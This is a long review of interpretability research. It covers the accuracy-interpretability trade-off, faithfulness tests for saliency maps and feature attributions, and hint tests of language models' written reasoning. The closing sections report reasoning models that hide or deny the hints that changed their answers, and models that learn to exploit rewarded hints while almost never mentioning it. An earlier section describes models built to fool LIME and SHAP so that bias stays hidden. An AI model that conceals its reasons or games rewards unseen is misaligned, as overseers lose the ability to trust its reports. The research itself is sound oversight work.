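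Noise in the data enlarges the set. Suppose a detailed model always picks the likelier outcome for each loan applicant, while a simple rule picks the other outcome for 10% of them. If applicants' circumstances determine whether they repay, the detailed model is right 100% of the time and the simple rule 90%. If the likelier outcome happens only 70% of the time, the detailed model scores 70% and the simple rule scores 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%, because some of its worse guesses are right by luck. If the likelier outcome happens 55% of the time, the scores are 55% and 54%. In general the gap is d(2p − 1), where d is the share of cases on which the two models differ and p is the probability of the likelier outcome. A lender willing to give up five percentage points of accuracy would have to reject the simple rule in the first case but could use it in the other two.

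Rearrest and loan default depend on many events that no database records, so accurate simple models plausibly exist for predicting them. However, Rudin presents this argument as a theory, supported mainly by the fact that very different algorithms often score about the same on the same dataset. A large Rashomon set may not contain a simple model, and finding one can take a lot of computation.

In the noisiest market, the two models are almost equally accurate but disagree about one applicant in ten. Whether those applicants get a loan depends on which model the lender happened to choose.

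### Comparisons across many datasets

Evidence from single cases depends on who picked them, so researchers have run the same methods on large collections of public datasets. Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, compared opaque and interpretable models on nearly 100 classification datasets. They could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets, but not on the rest.

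In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data (data in rows and columns). They studied generalised additive models, which learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results. A lender could plot the curve for debt and see how much each level of debt raises the predicted risk.

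The broadest comparison of interpretable methods is *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, by Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026). They ran nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes. They tuned each method for each dataset and kept the models small, for instance by limiting decision trees to a depth of six.

On numerical outcomes, the methods ranked clearly. The explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, performed best, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. On yes/no outcomes, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them. They also could not reliably predict which method would do best on a dataset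 from its size, balance or complexity.

All sixteen entries in this comparison are interpretable, so it cannot measure what a lender loses by refusing to use an opaque model. It does show that, for numerical outcomes, a study that uses linear regression as its only interpretable model will overstate the accuracy lost by requiring an interpretable model. Simpler models can also take longer to train. Billa and colleagues found that a method that searches for the best small decision tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with slightly lower accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

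### Interpretable versions of tabular foundation models

The opaque models that interpretable models are compared with have improved. A *tabular foundation model* is a large neural network that its developers train in advance on a huge number of datasets, many of them artificial. A lender, for example, can give the network its past cases and a new application, and the network predicts the result without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested one such model, TabICLv2, against older methods and their own interpretable alternative, TICL³. They used four benchmark collections containing 386 dataset entries in all. The table gives average accuracy for five of the methods. TabICLv2 and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, are both opaque.

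| Benchmark (number of datasets) | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | TICL³ | Explainable boosting machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 87.2% | 84.9% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 79.9% | 81.7% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

The size of the trade-off depends on which two models one compares. When results are weighted by the number of datasets, the explainable boosting machine trails CatBoost by about 1 point of accuracy, which fits Rudin's claim fairly well. The gap to TabICLv2 is about 3.5 points for the explainable boosting machine, about 8.5 for logistic regression and only 1.1 for TICL³. A lender with a few hundred test cases could hardly detect a 1.1-point gap, but over a million decisions it would mean about 11,000 more mistakes.

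The gaps were wider for numerical outcomes. On 119 datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues measured each method's typical error relative to the spread of the outcomes. The error was 0.479 for TabICLv2, 0.515 for TICL³, 0.601 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.702 for a linear model, so the explainable boosting machine's error was about 25% larger than TabICLv2's. They limited the training data for classification to 1,600 rows. Complex models usually benefit more from extra data, so the results may understate the gap for an organisation with millions of records.

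TICL³ comes close to the foundation model's accuracy partly by relying on that model. It first fits one linear rule to the model's predictions across the whole dataset. For each new case, it then finds the 400 past cases that the model represents as most similar and fits a second linear rule to the first rule's errors on them. The prediction is the sum of the two rules. Each feature's contribution to the score is exact because the same coefficients produce both the score and the explanation.

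That explanation is sound but incomplete. It leaves out how the features determined the past cases the network selected and the coefficients that resulted. As Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge, a feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that her income added nothing to her score, even though with a different income the network would have compared her with different borrowers and applied a different rule. A faster variant of the method was nearly as accurate, but its explanation of the predicted class was all zeros for 44% of real cases.

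The method also gives up a single rule that everyone can read. On ten of the datasets, the shared linear rule alone was 76.1% accurate, and adding the case-by-case corrections raised this to 89.9%. But the corrections give each applicant her own linear rule, so an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats people in general would have to study many rules.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents KernelICL, a method that explains predictions by past cases instead of features. It replaces the last stage of an earlier foundation model, TabICL, with a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A doctor could look up the patients behind a prediction and check whether they resemble her current patient. Across 55 datasets, the best-ranked version of KernelICL was 82.87% accurate, against 83.05% for TabICL.

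But that version spread its weight over many cases. Miftachov and colleagues calculated how many equally weighted cases would be equivalent, and the average was about 29% of the training set. With 1,000 past patients, the doctor would have to review nearly 300. When they restricted the method to five past cases, which is few enough to check, accuracy fell to 81.28%, about 1.8 points below TabICL and ten times the headline gap. Even then, the doctor sees only which five patients the network treats as similar, because its measure of similarity remains opaque.

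### Datasets where simple models do much worse

Averages over hundreds of datasets can hide large losses on a few. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared methods on seven datasets, four of which appear below. The scores are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights every class equally. A perfect score is 1. XGBoost is another opaque combination of decision trees.

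| Dataset | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | Features active per XNNTab prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 19 |
| Car ratings | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 27 |
| Forest cover | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 115 |
| Gesture phases | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 32 |

Logistic regression nearly matches XGBoost on credit risk but does much worse on the other three datasets. On car ratings, the problem is the linear form, because a decision tree, which is also interpretable, does almost as well as XGBoost. On forest cover and gestures, both simple models do much worse than XGBoost. According to the survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), more complex models can be more accurate when the function to be learned is complex, the cases cover a wide range of values, and there is enough data to fit a complex model. The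 forest dataset, with 581,012 rows, meets at least the last condition.

XNNTab, a method proposed by Elhadri and colleagues, narrows these gaps. It trains a neural network and then a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few active features. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features, and a separate program looks for a short rule to describe each one. The rules are easy to read, averaging about 2.4 conditions, but a typical forest prediction uses 115 features. Elhadri and colleagues also acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and that some features have none. On income data, the rules they selected for display described between 24% and 82% of the training cases that strongly activated the feature. XNNTab predicts about as well as an ordinary neural network, but people still have to rely on partial descriptions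 to understand it.

### Images and language

A single pixel means very little, so image recognition does not meet Rudin's condition that features be meaningful. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy there, and looks for interpretability inside the network instead. One design compares parts of a picture with parts of training images and chooses a label from the weighted sum of the resemblances. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. Networks of this type have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, although they are harder to train. The viewer can see which parts matched, but a deep network still calculates the resemblance, and nobody could work through that calculation by hand.

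Simple models can sort text into categories, though with some loss of accuracy. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) compared logistic regression with BigBird, a neural language model of the time, and found that logistic regression classified less accurately but had substantially better explanations. But no model small enough for a person to read comes close to a large language model at writing text or computer code. An organisation that needs these tasks done cannot switch to a rule list, so it has to decide whether partial explanations of an opaque model are good enough.

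### Interpretable models can give needlessly long reasons

The case for accepting a small loss of accuracy assumes that people get a better explanation in return. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022), a study of machine learning for public policy, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but it also did not find interpretable models to be more explainable. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes preliminary user studies, also prompted by Rudin's argument, in which people considered a neural network with SHAP explanations explainable. These judgements don't show that the explanations were faithful or that they improved anyone's decisions.

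Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, raise a logical objection to the usual way of explaining a decision tree's output, which is to list the tests along the path that the case followed. This list is always sufficient for the result, but it can include tests that made no difference.

The two-out-of-three loan model has this problem. If the lender draws it as a tree that checks income first, then debt, then credit history, the refused applicant's path reads "steady income, high debt, short history", although the last two facts are enough for a refusal. Reordering the tests only moves the problem to other applicants, because whichever test comes first, some people will get one result on it and the opposite result on the other two. Their paths will include the first test needlessly.

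The redundancy can be much worse in larger trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite a proof that a path can test every feature when one would be enough. They also measured redundancy in trees and rule lists trained on public datasets. For trees built with one modern tool, an average of about 60% of the conditions in an explanation were unnecessary on the worst datasets. For rule lists, the worst averages were about 50%. Many datasets also had cases with no redundancy. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, at least 10 of the 19 tests on one path were unnecessary.

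This weakens the claim that an interpretable model is its own best explanation, but it does not make an opaque model preferable. The long reasons are still true, and a program can shorten them without introducing error. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev shortened them in a small fraction of a second per case. Finding the best short explanation of a neural network, by contrast, is intractable in the worst case (see the previous section).

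### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

Benchmarks usually draw their training and test cases from the same source, while a deployed model is used on new people and with new equipment. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's body. A shortcut like this can raise a benchmark score and then fail when a hospital buys different machines. Billa and colleagues tried to imitate such changes by altering the mix of outcomes between training and testing. For numerical outcomes, the best interpretable methods still performed best, though decision trees did relatively worse. They did not test opaque models or study any model in actual use.

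Benchmarks also take the recorded inputs as given, though in practice someone may have to type them in. Rudin notes that if 1% of entries contain an error, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain at least one. With 130 entries and independent errors, the share is about 73%. For a rule list that needs only age, sex and number of priors, it is about 3%. Two models with equal benchmark scores could therefore differ in accuracy when people enter the data by hand.

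Benchmark comparisons also leave out cost. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* argues that weighing only accuracy against explainability is too simple for finance, where firms must also satisfy regulators and stay within a budget. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable effort and expertise to build, but considers this less expensive than using a flawed model when the stakes are high.

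Finally, these benchmarks score the model alone, whereas a judge, doctor or loan officer often makes the final decision. If a readable model helps a loan officer catch one in ten of its wrong predictions, a model that is 85% accurate would lead to 86.5% correct decisions, provided the officer never overrules a correct prediction. That would more than make up for a one-point gap in accuracy. If readability instead leads the officer to overrule correct predictions more often than wrong ones, the decisions would get worse. Researchers need experiments with people, not just accuracy tables, to tell which of these happens.

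## Tests of explanation methods: how often they misdescribe the model

An explanation that misdescribes the model is unlikely to help a loan officer catch wrong predictions. Researchers can test for such errors without recruiting loan officers, by changing the inputs or the model and checking whether the results fit the explanation. Most of these tests concern feature attribution. For an image, an attribution method usually produces a *saliency map*, a picture whose brightest pixels have the highest attribution scores.

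### How researchers measure faithfulness

The easiest tests to run delete inputs. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the model's score for its answer falls when the tester deletes the inputs that the explanation lists. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when the tester deletes everything else. A good explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. *Infidelity* is the average squared difference, over many altered inputs, between the change in output that the attribution scores predict and the actual change.

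*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proved that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a lender's risk score adds 60 points for a bankruptcy, a court judgment or both, and 30 points for high debt. An applicant with all three scores 90. One explanation names only her bankruptcy, and another names only her debt. Sufficiency favours the first, because the bankruptcy alone would give her 60 points and the debt alone only 30. Comprehensiveness favours the second, because removing the debt would lower her score to 60, while removing the bankruptcy would leave it at 90, since the court judgment would still count.

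Both explanations are true, and neither measure is faulty. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to determine which measure to use. If the applicant wants to lower her score by changing one thing, the explanation rated higher on comprehensiveness is more useful. In practice the measures often agree. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret documents, found that five faithfulness measures ranked explanation methods similarly, although two others did not correlate with the rest.

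Some tests are too easy to pass. One checks whether the attribution scores add up to the change in the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods whose formula guarantees this sum pass automatically. SHAP is one of these methods, but its scores can still mislead, as the impossibility theorem for feature attribution shows.

When testers delete part of an image, they have to fill the gap with something, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what they use. The altered image may also be unlike anything the network was trained on, and the network's accuracy may fall for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with a constant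 colour. The accuracy of a network trained on the intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so they still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

In a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", the tester deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. In an artificial problem with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, the worst possible ranking looked good without retraining. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad. On three collections of photographs, three common attribution methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy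 estimates did much better.

The drawback of retraining is that the new network is not the one the explanation described. If a tester deleted bankruptcies from the lender's data, a retrained model could learn to rely on court judgments instead. Its accuracy might hardly change, even if the original model had relied entirely on bankruptcies. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and delete different fractions of the pixels to detect it.

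A later criticism of ROAR is more damaging. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated 2026) reports what happens when saliency maps are blurred before the test. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions. The likely reason is that blurring makes the test delete solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than deleting scattered pixels. On bird photographs, deleting a random rectangle covering half the image cut accuracy after retraining to 28%, while deleting half the pixels at random left it at 71%. Neither deletion used any knowledge of the network, so a method can beat a random ranking on ROAR partly because its maps highlight solid patches.

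Researchers can avoid these problems by altering the data so that they know which feature the network must use. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes reassigning the labels so that the original features predict them poorly, then adding a feature that predicts them well, such as a watermark. A network that still reaches high accuracy must be using the watermark, so a faithful map should highlight it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early benchmark on this principle and found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. However, a network with an artificial shortcut may be easier or harder to explain than one in ordinary use.

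### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map that would look the same for any network cannot help a developer find faults in a particular one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and comparing the map after each step with the original.

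The *plain gradient* scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the output, and its maps changed as they should when layers of the network were randomized. GradCAM, which marks broad regions using a late layer, also passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while it computes the gradient, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after many layers were random, so an analyst judging by eye could have missed that the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost at once.

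In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the networks could only memorise them. The networks got more than 95% of the training images right and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without a trained network.

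Later researchers showed that this test can fail a sound method. A picture of a single digit contains nothing else to highlight, so the correct maps for a trained and an untrained network could well be similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the untrained ones. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on these tasks.

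Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that bad maps can also do well. Two maps of pure noise have almost nothing in common, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score. They also explain why a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomizing the upper layers won't change that, so the lake should stay dark in both maps. When they covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, reversing the order from 2018.

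Some researchers changed the methods instead. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients for all labels, while most methods use only the gradient for the chosen label, and sets irrelevant pixels to zero. With these changes, two existing methods passed the sanity checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, in its image tests, every method that left the gradients unmodified gave different explanations when the model's weights were randomized.

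These corrections make the 2018 rankings unreliable, but an experiment that planted a known cue in the training photographs supports the original worry. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 9,600 photographs. For one group of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For a second group, they put it on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carried no information about the animal. A third group was trained without watermarks.

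The first group used the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these networks scored 0.92 on new images with the same pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group scored 0.89 on both sets of images. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

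A map can be right to give the watermark some importance. A network from the second group may have to detect the watermark to ignore it, and the third group's accuracy fell slightly when watermarks appeared, so those pixels had some influence. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, which mattered in the earlier tests. But a developer looking for shortcuts needs to tell the first group from the other two, and the maps were nearly useless for that. The result also weakens a well-known success story, in which a saliency map revealed that a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The network may well have used the watermark, but the map would probably have highlighted it even if the network hadn't.

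### One map for a husky and a flute

Rudin gives an example in which the problem is what a saliency map leaves out. A network is given a photograph of a Siberian husky. One map shows the evidence for a husky, and a second shows the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps are almost identical, and both highlight the dog.

Both maps could be accurate, since the pixels on the dog could affect the flute score as well as the husky score, and a deletion test might confirm both. The maps show which pixels the network uses but not how it uses them, so someone who saw only the maps could not tell why the network chose one label over the other. In the terms of the first section, such a map can be sound but too incomplete to explain the decision.

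Rudin objects to the habit of publishing only the map for the correct label. A reader who sees a highlighted dog beside the word "husky" tends to assume that the network recognises dogs by sensible features, but the map could look just as convincing if the network were always wrong. A single photograph cannot show how common such pairs are, but a developer can easily produce maps for several labels and compare them. The 2019 repair builds a similar comparison, across all the labels, into the map itself.

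### Different methods name different top factors

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. They measured how far two explanations of the same prediction agreed on the top factors, their order and the direction of their effects.

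Disagreement varied widely. For a neural network trained on seven features of each defendant in the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Methods disagreed more on German credit data, which have 20 features, and more still on news articles, where for most pairs fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words held the same rank in both lists. On photographs divided into large patches, LIME and SHAP mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But when two gradient methods ranked individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

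Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a risk score might equal 30 times an applicant's debt-to-income ratio plus 2 points for each late payment. The plain gradient is 30 for debt and 2 for late payments, so it ranks debt first. Gradient × input multiplies each of these figures by the applicant's actual value. For an applicant with a ratio of 0.4 and ten late payments, that gives 12 for debt and 20 for late payments, so it ranks late payments first. Both calculations are exact, but the gradient measures the effect of adding one unit of a factor, while gradient × input measures how much of the applicant's present score each factor accounts for.

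This fits the pattern that Krishna and colleagues observed on the COMPAS data. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. *GRANITE* (2026) therefore counts a difference as disagreement only if both explanations are meant to measure the same kind of influence. It traces the remaining disagreement to how a method treats features it has hidden and how it divides up effects that depend on several features together. Its proposed method then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

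*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it. Developers would then not have to choose between methods, but methods can agree and all be wrong, as the five that highlighted the uninformative watermark were. In 86% of the responses to a survey by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule to choose between methods, such as picking a favourite, or did not know what to do.

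Because there is no agreed method, a lender can also run six methods on each refusal and, without falsifying anything, send the applicant whichever result is hardest to dispute.

### Explanations that hide bias

A dishonest owner can go further and design the model to mislead the explanation method. Such a model can base its decisions on a protected characteristic such as race while its explanations name harmless factors. Krishna and colleagues cite demonstrations that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated this way. This is possible because an explanation method draws on only part of a model's behaviour, and the owner controls that part.

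The demonstrations show that such deception can work, but they do not show that any lender or court supplier has practised it. They matter most to auditors, because a developer looking for bugs in her own model has no reason to trick herself and can treat an explanation as imperfect evidence. An auditor who suspects discrimination cannot treat a harmless-looking explanation as evidence of innocence, since a guilty owner could have arranged it. A high average score on a faithfulness test does not help if the owner knew which test the auditor would use. An owner would find it much harder to defeat a comparison of the model's decisions across groups, made on real cases that the owner did not select.

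### Smoother maps describe a smoother function

Plain gradient maps are usually grainy, and many methods smooth them to make them easier to read. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much less faithful to the network this makes the maps. Most image networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. This gives each unit's response a sharp corner at zero, and a network with many such corners can react abruptly to a change in a single pixel. The grain therefore partly reflects how the network behaves.

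SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradients. Suppose a lender's risk score stays flat until debt reaches 40% of income, then rises by 2 points for each extra percentage point. For an applicant at 39%, the gradient is 0. If the noisy copies of her debt ratio spread evenly from 34% to 44%, four-tenths of them lie above 40%, so the average gradient is 0.8. That is the correct slope for a version of the score that bends gradually around 40%, but the lender's own score has a slope of either 0 or 2. The average may still be useful to the applicant because it shows that a little more debt could raise her risk score.

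Mehrpanah and colleagues measure a map's complexity by its *expected frequency*, the average fineness of its detail. They estimate a map's unfaithfulness by the difference between its expected frequency and that of the plain gradient, which they call the *explanation gap*. They compare a network that uses ReLU units with a second one trained with rounded versions of those units. The table shows averages over 1,000 images, in the study's own units.

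| Method | Complexity, ReLU network | Gap, ReLU network | Complexity, rounded network | Gap, rounded network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

On the ordinary network, SmoothGrad reduced complexity by about a quarter and produced a gap of 0.104. Rounding the units reduced the complexity of the plain gradient by almost half and produced no gap, because the network had become smoother. The trade-off between a readable map and a faithful one therefore depends on the network as well as the method. On two standard networks trained on ImageNet, GradCAM had the largest gap of the methods tested.

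The gap is a narrow measure of faithfulness. It is zero by definition for the plain gradient, which did poorly in the deletion tests of Hooker and Binder and their colleagues. It also compares only how fine the detail is, not where it lies. Moving every highlight to the opposite side of the picture would leave the expected frequency unchanged, so the gap could be zero even for a map that highlights the wrong object. A large gap is a reason to distrust a smoothed map, but a small one is only weak evidence that the map is faithful.

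Rounding the units also requires the organisation to train and deploy a new network, which may decide some cases differently, so the method can't explain a network already in use. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set accuracy to make the comparison fair, so their results don't show whether the rounded network could match the best accuracy of an ordinary one.

*Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit from *pruning*, which removes a network's less important connections. Pruned networks for recognising American and German traffic signs had maps that concentrated on fewer pixels and were more faithful. Suwal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, one of the tests on which Song and colleagues could improve scores just by blurring, so the finding about faithfulness needs confirmation by another test.

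### From a method's record to a single explanation

A method that fails a test can still produce a true explanation. Guided Backpropagation may outline a bird for a network that recognises the bird by its outline. But the map would look much the same if the network did not, so it gives the developer no reason to believe the explanation. Passing a test proves little more. Yona and Greenfeld note that they knew the correct maps only because they had designed the tasks, and that nobody has a correct map for ordinary photographs.

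Failure rates on one dataset do not reliably predict those on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to many models of similar accuracy and checked whether the features each method ranked highest were those the model was most sensitive to. Each method failed in 6% of cases on Californian house prices. On wine quality, where eleven chemical measurements are correlated, SHAP failed in 26% and LIME in 20%. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) likewise found that no attribution method was best under all its test conditions, and recommends that automated systems show users how faithful the chosen method has proved.

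Even if the failure rate has been measured on the lender's own model, an applicant can't be sure it applies to her explanation, because the failures may not be spread evenly across applicants. Suppose 6% of all explanations are wrong, 10% of applicants are self-employed, and every wrong explanation goes to one of them. The method would then be wrong for 60% of the self-employed and right for everyone else.

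## Tests on language models: written reasoning and sparse descriptions of their internals

Many large language models write step-by-step text before they answer, known as *written reasoning* or chain of thought, and users often read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have also built tools that describe the activity inside a model as a short list of active features. Both kinds of explanation are far easier to read than billions of weights, but they leave things out. Researchers mostly test them the way they test saliency maps, by changing the input or the network.

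### The hint test

Suppose a loan officer gives a language model an application, and the model recommends approval. The officer then resubmits the same file with a note saying that the branch manager would refuse, and the model recommends refusal. If the model's random variation is switched off, only the note can have changed the answer. If the model's written reasoning cites only the applicant's debt and credit history, it omits the note that changed the recommendation.

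The hint test repeats this comparison over many questions. It dates to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added cues to test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure step by step. The tester records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, picks one of the other options at random, and adds a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." The tester keeps only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option. The score is then

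number of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ number of switched answers.

A model can have a high score and still leave many influences unmentioned. If one model follows the hint on 10 questions out of 1,000 and mentions it in 2 of those answers, it scores 20% and leaves the hint unmentioned in 8. A model that follows the hint on 500 of the questions and mentions it in 250 answers scores 50%, but leaves it unmentioned in the other 250.

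The score also depends on who does the marking. Reasoning may mention a hint without identifying it as a reason for the answer, so researchers usually have another language model judge each case. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own marking 80% of the time. Young applied three marking methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall scores that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appeal to the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

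### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

The best-known results come from a 2025 study of reasoning models by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which used six kinds of hint. Chua and Evans ran a similar test earlier that year in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Young extended it to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The table gives some of the scores, with the Anthropic figures as Young reports them.

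| Model | Switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint | Study |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% | Chua and Evans |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | Chua and Evans |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% | Young |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% | Young |

The two scores for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the choice of hints and markers matters, since the model is the same. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies. Chua and Evans found that models trained to reason described the cue's influence much more reliably than any of the non-reasoning models they tested. In Young's study, training method and model family predicted the score better than size did.

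Models are also more open about some kinds of hint than others. In Young's tests, the lowest scores were for consistency hints, at 35.5%, and for hints that appealed to the user's opinion, at 53.9%. Young had expected models to be least open about hints hidden in a question's metadata or in code that appeared to grade the answer. Young also cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. An auditor who tests a model with one kind of hint therefore learns little about how it treats another.

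In the Anthropic study, reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. Anthropic also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints, but their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is worrying because training may reward the behaviour that developers hope to detect by reading the reasoning.

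People who see only the final answer learn even less. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. The gap could instead arise because the reasoning is usually much longer than the final answer, and a keyword search also counts passing mentions.

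### Leaving out a cause and denying it

The loan officer could get two quite different texts that both fail the hint test. The first says, correctly, that the applicant's debt is high and her credit history is short. Both facts may have counted against her, but the text omits the manager's note. The second says, falsely, that nobody at the bank had expressed a view on the application. Unlike the first, it gives an officer who believes it a reason not to wonder about such a note.

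*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although a hint had demonstrably affected their answers. The hint test counts such a denial the same as not mentioning the hint, so its scores do not measure how often the written reasoning contains a false statement.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of what the test counts as unfaithful is merely incomplete. They tested three small models on three sets of questions, and in every combination the reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of switched answers. They then replaced these texts with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so some of the texts had helped produce the answer, but a large share had made no difference.

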